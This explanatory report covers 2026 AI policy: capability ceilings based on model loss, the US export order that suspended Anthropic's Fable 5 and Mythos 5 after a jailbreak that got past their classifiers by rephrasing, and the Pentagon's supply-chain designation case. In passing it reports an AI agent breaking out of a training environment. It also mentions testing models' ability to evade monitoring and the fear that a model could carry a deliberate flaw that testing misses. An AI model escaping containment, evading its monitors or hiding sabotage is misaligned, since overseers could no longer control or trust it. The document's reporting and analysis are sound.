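A less drastic idea is for companies to keep working but agree not to exceed a certain level of capability. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, signed voluntary safety commitments on 29 September 2026. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for common limits on AI that exceeds human ability. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes their principle that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

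They suggested perplexity as the measure, following an article eight days earlier by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity indicates how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a vast body of writing. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first piece of text, *p*₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on for *n* pieces. Better predictions mean a lower loss. According to *OpenAI又想叫暂停* (苏, 2026), OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its GPT-6 models. At a loss of about 0.76, a model began solving a series of difficult mathematical problems. If these figures use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability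 of 37 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for the model at 0.76.

OpenAI argues that without a common limit, a cautious company would fall behind. It halted work on its strongest models for a time in September, after an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment, and said the halt came at "a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, an inspector or a penalty. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

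On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures and wants to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight. But he thinks loss alone is a poor basis for a limit because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as coding and learns from rewards. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149 on an index of overall capability. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it was the less capable model.

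Kaplan also warned that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, giving up almost nothing in the process. Honest companies might respond to a limit by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that departs from its developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

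OpenAI's history supports the first of these criticisms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came almost three years apart. A ceiling slightly beyond GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the progress between them. Some of the similarity may come from a change in how OpenAI divides text into pieces, which affects the loss.

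### Whom a ceiling would hold back

A single ceiling would apply to every company but would at first restrict only the leaders. Suppose no company may train a model to a loss below 0.74. One company is at 0.76, another is at 0.80, and each improves by 0.01 a month. The leader would have to stop after two months, and the follower would catch up four months later. A company well behind both might not reach the ceiling for years.

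Followers therefore gain from an agreed ceiling if the leaders obey it. A leader may still want one if it fears that a rival is about to overtake it, or if the ceiling is high enough to let it keep improving its current models. Some of OpenAI's critics suspect that it wants common limits to buy time, according to 苏. But OpenAI also gave its competitors useful information by publishing its figures, so the proposal had a downside for OpenAI. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes, in an account of Anthropic's reply, that a leader waiting at the ceiling could also spend the time finding better training methods. It could then move ahead quickly once the ceiling rose.

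The choice of measure would favour some companies over others. A limit on training compute helps a company that gets more capability from each chip. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 were each trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A ban on training runs above 10^26 operations would have allowed these models but stopped a less efficient competitor from building an equally capable one. The MIRI draft's limit is a hundred times lower. A limit on loss would instead favour the companies that are best at reinforcement learning.

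Anthropic may be one of those companies, but its figures don't show that Kaplan's position is self-serving. Its newest unreleased model, from November, had both a much lower loss and a higher capability score, so Anthropic might reach either kind of limit early. Outsiders can't easily tell which company would reach a limit on loss first, because each company tests its models on different text and divides it differently.

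Kaplan proposes tracking three other measures alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Together these would be harder to cheat and closer to the actual danger, but they would require more judgement. An examiner can calculate loss on a fixed text the same way for every model. Testing evasion requires the examiner to decide how hard to try to make a model evade its monitors, and a more determined examiner might fail a model that another would pass. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to place evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. To apply one ceiling fairly, those evaluators would need to run the same tests, with the same effort, at every company.

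## The June 2026 US order against two Anthropic models

The United States had no agreed ceiling and no common test in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its customers were foreign, so it had to switch both models off for everyone for 18 days.

### From launch to shutdown

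Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that could help a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to some members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws.

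Officials were already uneasy about Glasswing's membership. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them foreign, for access to Mythos. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. The additions reportedly included a South Korean telecommunications company that the government suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The *Washington Post* reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

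On Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. At 1 p.m. the next day, officials called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. They cited a "national security threat" but gave no details, according to an Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

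### How an order about foreigners stopped everyone

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, anywhere in the world. It threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

The order was an is-informed letter, like those BIS had sent to Nvidia about its chips. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department doesn't publish these letters. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed this letter and did not have to. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review export licence applications. One department could therefore stop a product within a day, while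 a company asking to resume would normally need several departments to consider its request.

American export law also has a "deemed export" rule that treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore applied to a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office as well as to a customer in Beijing. US citizens and permanent residents could still legally use the models.

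Anthropic had no reliable way to tell these groups apart. People open accounts with little more than an email address, and the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that they can easily disguise their location. Suppose a service has 100 million users, half of them foreign, and a nationality check that is right 99 per cent of the time. The check would admit 500,000 foreigners, and each could put the company in breach of the order. The penalties made it safer to turn away lawful customers, as sanctions penalties do for banks. Screening would have been hard even for Mythos 5, because the few organisations that used it employed foreigners too.

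Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). If it can screen users by nationality, a similar order would not affect Americans. By Justice Jackson's reasoning, such an order would also be easier to impose, because it would burden only foreign nationals, most of whom cannot vote against the government that issued it.

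### How much disruption it caused

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure suggests how many people could have used the model, but far fewer can have come to depend on it, because it had been out for only three days. Anthropic's other models stayed online, including Claude Opus 4.8, its best public model before Fable 5.

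Some of the clearest harm was to people who defend computer systems. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter arguing that the order hampered efforts to find and fix software flaws, as The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports. The article also reports that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers lost tools without warning. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, was evaluating both models when it lost access. The European Union had spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos and lost it within days of Anthropic's offer, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

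Nobody seems to have published a total for the money lost. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and it was preparing to go public. During the ban, the forecasting company FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its shares by 21 May 2027 from about 88 per cent to about 78 per cent. FutureSearch reasoned that Anthropic would have to warn investors that the government could switch off its best product at short notice. The estimate assumed that the dispute might drag on.

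### The trusted-partner exemption

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees. The annex covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline, even though it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. The government knew who would be using Mythos 5, whereas anyone could open a Fable 5 account.

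Chatham House notes that every organisation on this first list was American. Britain had asked for an exemption earlier in the month, but a source close to Trump told the *Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one. An American company on the list could therefore search its software with Mythos 5 while a British competitor could not. The US government had some reason to start with American organisations, since it could vet them more easily and had already objected to one foreign member of Glasswing, but it published no rule for who qualified.

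Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Every organisation on the list therefore had a reason to avoid offending the administration, even if no official made a threat.

Four days later, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security problems, help write standards for later releases, and tell the government about malicious use. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) quotes the letter as reserving the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances change or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". It notes that the letter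 set no criteria for doing so and provided no hearing or appeal. The law firm Spencer Fane represented a customer suing over the order, so it isn't neutral.

### Is using a model an export?

The first letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence because there is an "unacceptable risk" of an item reaching a military-intelligence service in a country such as China or Russia.

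Mayer Brown, also a law firm, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities provide a factual basis for that risk, but calls the use of this regulation against every foreigner in the world unprecedented. The interim-controls law requires consultation and public notice, and a bipartisan letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked whether the department had met those requirements.

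Both grounds also depend on there being an export. Someone in London who asks Fable 5 a question sends text to a server and gets text back. Lawyers have considered three things that the department might count as leaving the country:

- **The weights.** Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks these fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on them would reach only foreign employees, possibly including researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.
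- **The answers.** Export law covers information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. However, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter put the licence requirement on the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.
- **Access.** This seems to be the department's position, and it was new. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if nobody transfers the underlying technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June.

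In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use of controlled technology. Critics infer from the bill that BIS did not already have this power. The bill is fairly weak evidence for that, because legislators sometimes spell out powers that an agency already has. The advisory opinions are stronger evidence, since they were BIS's own reading of the law.

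The department's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which a developer asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. This can transfer some of the first model's abilities without its weights. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of distilling its models. The Harvard essay counters that the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs, even though an engineer can work backwards from one to something like its source code. This argument is convincing for customers who ask a model for help with their work, but less so for a company that sends millions of questions to copy the model.

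Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, later told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

No court decided the question. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government. Legion was an American customer, but some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion asked the court to set the order aside, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers under export and emergency law.

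Legion dropped the case after the models came back. Its lawyer said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off AI services "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic never sued over the order, and HSF Kramer says it chose to work with the government instead. Anthropic wanted its models back quickly, and negotiating was probably faster than suing. Because no judge ruled on the government's legal theory, the government can use it again, and if the next order is lifted as quickly, it may also end before a ruling.

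### Amazon's part

Amazon had a great deal to lose from an order against Anthropic. It had invested $13 billion in the company since 2023 and planned to invest as much as $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. Fortune (2026) credits Anthropic with more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter, and Amazon also sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. These interests make Amazon's report look less like Stigler's kind of capture, in which a company gets the state to stop a competitor, even though Amazon develops its own AI models.

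According to people familiar with Amazon who spoke to Herrera and Nolan, the company promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy reportedly stressed that he worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those from other companies. These sources may have wanted to show Amazon in a good light. Fortune (2026) notes that it's unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request.

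Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, but does not name them. If any of them competed with Anthropic and had no investment in it, they would have had a clearer reason than Amazon to want the models withdrawn.

Kessler denied that any of this decided the matter. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told the committee. He said the order was based on the department's evaluation of the risk of letting the model spread. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department.

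The timing makes this hard to accept in full. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday, and Lutnick's letter arrived on Friday evening, which left little time for a new evaluation. Kessler could still be right that the decision rested on older concerns, since the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and intelligence officials had already wanted controls. In that case, the call may have prompted the decision without being the reason for it.

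Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI's work does little to support the order. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in summarising CAISI's view favourably.

The reported facts show how much officials depended on companies for evidence, but they do not show that Amazon captured the Commerce Department. A regulator that learns about dangerous flaws mainly from a developer's investors and competitors will hear most about the models those companies choose to test.

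### Whether the order was a punishment

David Sacks, who by then co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, published the administration's account on Saturday 13 June. He said officials had told Anthropic about the jailbreak and that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, refused to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware, the government then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the order once Anthropic fixed the problem. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying the company "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

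The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5, while Anthropic's side describes a sudden demand at 1 p.m. They largely agree that Anthropic was unwilling to withdraw the model voluntarily, but they dispute whether it should have done so.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak revealed nothing dangerous. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much less capable than Fable 5. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who supported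 the company's view and told Axios that the researchers had asked only what "normal defenders would ask AI".

The worry about abuse comes from an earlier dispute. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. After the June order, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote that "every passing day proves why that was the right move". Sacks denied that the dispute led to the order. The software developer and blogger Reece (2026) accepted that this might be true, but thought mistrust between the two sides had surely influenced the decision.

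Critics at free-market think tanks objected most to the government treating similar models differently. R Street wrote that using export controls selectively against a "disfavored firm" was bad security policy, and that any later administration could do the same to a company it found inconvenient. Frazier (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, argued that government should treat like cases alike, so other developers with similar models should have received letters too. Frazier also objected that the rule was secret and that Anthropic could not have known about it in time to comply.

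Two facts suggest that the order was not simply revenge. The government lifted it after 18 days, once Anthropic had improved its safeguards, even though the Pentagon dispute continued. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at first, and OpenAI did so on 26 June. OpenAI got a request before launch and Anthropic got an order after launch, but officials had less reason to hurry with GPT-5.6 because it was not yet in public use.

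Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). It may have been partly both. Officials who already distrusted the company would have been quicker to believe the worst about its model and to doubt its assurances. A written finding from an independent reviewer would have made the two motives much easier to tell apart.

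### The case for acting quickly

Officials had good reasons not to wait. Anthropic had itself warned that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and Fable 5 was the same model with safeguards. On Thursday evening, officials heard that someone had got past those safeguards. They could not be sure how narrow the jailbreak was, or whether criminals and foreign spies had also found it. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quotes, thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a munition, because a government would eventually believe that description.

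In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless adds that these controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that they exist to govern civilian products with military uses, such as a leading AI model.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, offers the more general defence that a government "can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated". Waiting for proof may therefore mean acting too late. This argument is strongest when a developer releases a model's weights, because nobody can then recall them. Fable 5's weights were still on servers that Anthropic could switch off at any time. But an attacker who had used the model to find an unknown flaw in banking software, for example, would still know about the flaw after the model went offline.

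These arguments justify a short emergency halt better than they justify how the government ran this one. By the standard of the 2008 Kadi judgment, officials should have given their reasons promptly. Lutnick's letter contained no specific reasons, and Anthropic said that evening that it had received only verbal evidence. A fourteen-day limit that only an independent reviewer could extend would have forced someone to examine the evidence by 26 June.

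### What changed before the order ended

The main technical change was a new classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, and that the rare failures may not give an attacker enough detail to be useful. If exactly 1 per cent of attempts succeeded and each was independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. But repeated attempts are easier to notice, and Anthropic monitors for misuse. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the settlement still inconveniences customers.

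The underlying model was as capable as before. Officials had reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, but they did not get them, and Anthropic maintains that such safeguards are probably impossible for any model. Fable 5 had not become immune to jailbreaks, so that can't be why the order ended.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, rapid warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official research. It was already doing some of this. An executive order of 2 June had asked developers to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before release, but it called this voluntary and ruled out compulsory licensing. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow that process. The order against the two Anthropic models began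 as a way to disable them, but by the end it also worked as a sanction, because the government kept them off while it obtained commitments about future models.

Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft has four criteria:

1. How much the jailbreak adds to what people can do with other tools.
2. How many kinds of attack it helps with.
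3. How little work it takes to turn it into an attack.
4. How easily someone could find out about it.

Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right, and apparently low on the second. It might score higher on the third, since Fortune reports that the researchers succeeded simply by rephrasing a question. The overall result would depend on the relative weights given to ease and danger. A published scale should still make it harder for officials to treat similar jailbreaks differently. But the companies drafting the scale would also be subject to it, and they could choose weights that suited their own models. Anthropic has invited other developers to join, which would help if the smaller ones have time to take part.

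### Which models a capability rule would have reached

Hoefer distinguishes two ways of deciding when to restrict a model. The first is to check whether the model adds to what an adversary could already do with other tools. The second is to check only whether the model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic used the first test in its defence. The government seems to have used a version of the second with a high threshold, because an official told Axios that other companies' models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that anything at or above it would have to go through the administration.

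The choice of threshold would have made a large difference to whom a general rule stopped:

| Rule | Models it would have covered in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Overall hacking ability at the level of Mythos | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then probably GPT-5.6 |
| Able to find the flaws in Amazon's report | Also Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |
| Able to write the single demonstration of an attack | Also five more models, including Haiku 4.5 |

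Under the first rule, it was reasonable to stop Anthropic's models and leave the others alone if the official was right about their abilities. But a general threshold that only one company has reached in effect targets that company, at least until a competitor catches up. GPT-5.6 arrived two weeks later, and the government's request to OpenAI is the best evidence that officials meant the threshold to apply to everyone.

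The other two rules fit the jailbreak that prompted the order, and they would have stopped much of the American industry, but not Kimi K2.7, which anyone could obtain freely. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". If the government had needed to do that to stop Fable 5, it would probably have asked for better evidence first. That hesitation would have prevented a needless shutdown if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, but it would have left a dangerous tool in public use during the deliberations if officials were right.

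Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control on all models that meet stated technical criteria, using a category of export law for newly identified technologies. A company could then check whether the control covered its model before launch, and a court could check whether BIS had followed its own rule. The executive order of 2 June instead gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials may have good reason to keep such tests secret, since a published list of hacking tasks would help attackers and let developers train for the test. But a company that failed a secret test would have difficulty finding out whether its rivals had faced the same one.

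## The Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic

No court ruled on the June export order, but two have ruled on an earlier action against Anthropic. On 3 March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models without restrictions. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation unlawfully punished the company for criticising the government. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

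### What the designations do

A supply-chain risk designation keeps a company's products out of the Pentagon's systems, including those supplied through other contractors. Claude stayed on sale to everyone else because the designation doesn't take products off the market.

The older law dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a global technology industry had left the Pentagon's computers open to attack. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, weapons and commanding troops. In 2012 the Pentagon described the threat as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

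The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines supply-chain risk more broadly. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, says the act is rarely used. After designating Anthropic under the act, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company, began removing Claude and barred contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

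| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage and other subversion | Also "manipulation" that could deny a product's function |
| Court | Federal trial court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

Neither law lets the Pentagon control a contractor's unrelated business. A company that builds both fighter jets and airliners could still use Claude to design the airliners.

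### Two forbidden uses

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had a Top Secret clearance and, from July 2025, a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance.

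In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that operate without human involvement. A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in either, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. If that is true, the disagreement was mainly about who should decide which uses are allowed.

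On 24 February Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth then announced the designation and added that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic.

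### Why the Pentagon acted

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin applied a First Amendment retaliation test. A company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

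Judge Lin inferred the motive from officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The Pentagon's only risk analysis was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract, who complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Michael wrote the memo one business day after Hegseth had announced the decision. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

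Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals court's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, found that the Pentagon had acted because of Anthropic's "refusal to assent to a contract term", not its support for AI regulation. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this finding, since he tied the designation to the contract before Amodei publicly refused. But Lin was concerned with different speech, Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon during the negotiations, and Michael's memo lists that criticism among the reasons for the designation. The refusal and the criticism probably both contributed.

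Even if the refusal was the only motive, the designation could still be an abuse, because Hegseth would have used a power meant to protect military systems as leverage in a negotiation. The majority answered that Anthropic's control over Claude was itself a security risk.

### What Anthropic could do to Claude

Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version first. The government did not rebut this evidence but argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

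The majority held that Anthropic's control over future versions of Claude was enough to establish a supply-chain risk. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon needs new versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but they read the 2018 act as making the risk depend on "what Anthropic does, not why".

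Testing might well miss a deliberate flaw. If a model misbehaved on one request in a million, 100,000 random test requests would have only about a 10 per cent chance of exposing it. But tests of another company's model would be just as likely to miss such a flaw.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She reasoned that "manipulate" should cover only intentionally subversive and deceptive conduct, because the act lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract.

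### Why only Anthropic

Government lawyers conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, but argued that the difference was that the Pentagon no longer trusted Anthropic. Lin rejected this as a sufficient reason because it would let a defence secretary designate any supplier he found arrogant or difficult.

The Pentagon had a reasonable answer to the charge of unequal treatment. It wanted the same clause in every AI contract, and Hegseth said other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. That is a good reason to buy from those suppliers, but a weaker reason to label Anthropic a security threat. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, so a competitor benefited, but that doesn't show OpenAI asked for the designation.

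The majority's reading of the act would also make it easier to single out a company. Every leading developer trains new versions of its models, so the Pentagon could designate almost any developer it chose. This is the freedom to "pick and choose" that worried Justice Jackson. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same treatment.

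The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, also describes the designation as retaliation. It objects that the administration has "repeatedly singled out one AI company" while asking others only to follow voluntary rules, and argues that any rules must be "rational and evenhanded". The groups that joined its court brief ranged from the free-market Cato Institute to Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group (Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, *Brief of Amici Curiae*, 2026). EFF's complaint about unequal treatment is stronger for the June export order than for the Pentagon's contract, because Anthropic had refused a term that the Pentagon wanted from everyone.

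### The case for the government

The best argument for the Pentagon is that soldiers must be able to rely on their equipment, and that elected leaders should decide how to use it within the law. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer filed the only outside brief for the government on the appeals court's docket. Anthropic's supporters there included employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, and 149 former judges.

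Michael gave two examples of the problem. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to the restrictions, which could be disastrous during a battle. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record linked this to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

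Both examples are weaker than they appear. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude. The restrictions were also only contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Claude would have kept running if a commander had ignored them, though a legal dispute might have followed.

The Pentagon could also have bought another company's model, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The Pentagon's lawyers replied that Claude might still reach military systems through subcontractors. Lin noted that Michael never mentioned this concern in his memo, and that ordinary procurement rules already seemed to address it.

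### How far the judges deferred

Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but she checked whether officials had behaved as if they believed their own explanation. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, and the government later discussed working with the company on Mythos. Lin thought neither action was consistent with a real fear of sabotage.

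The appeals court's majority asked mainly whether the Pentagon had grounds for its conclusion, and found "ample support". That test is easier to pass, because an official who wants to punish a company can usually point to some real risk. Judges have reason to be cautious, since they know less than the Pentagon about military operations and a wrong decision could get people killed. But they don't need military expertise to compare officials' stated reasons with their emails and public statements.

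The two courts also differed on alternatives to designation. Both laws allow a designation only when less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Lin found that Hegseth had asserted this with no sign that anyone had considered other measures. The majority accepted that he could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

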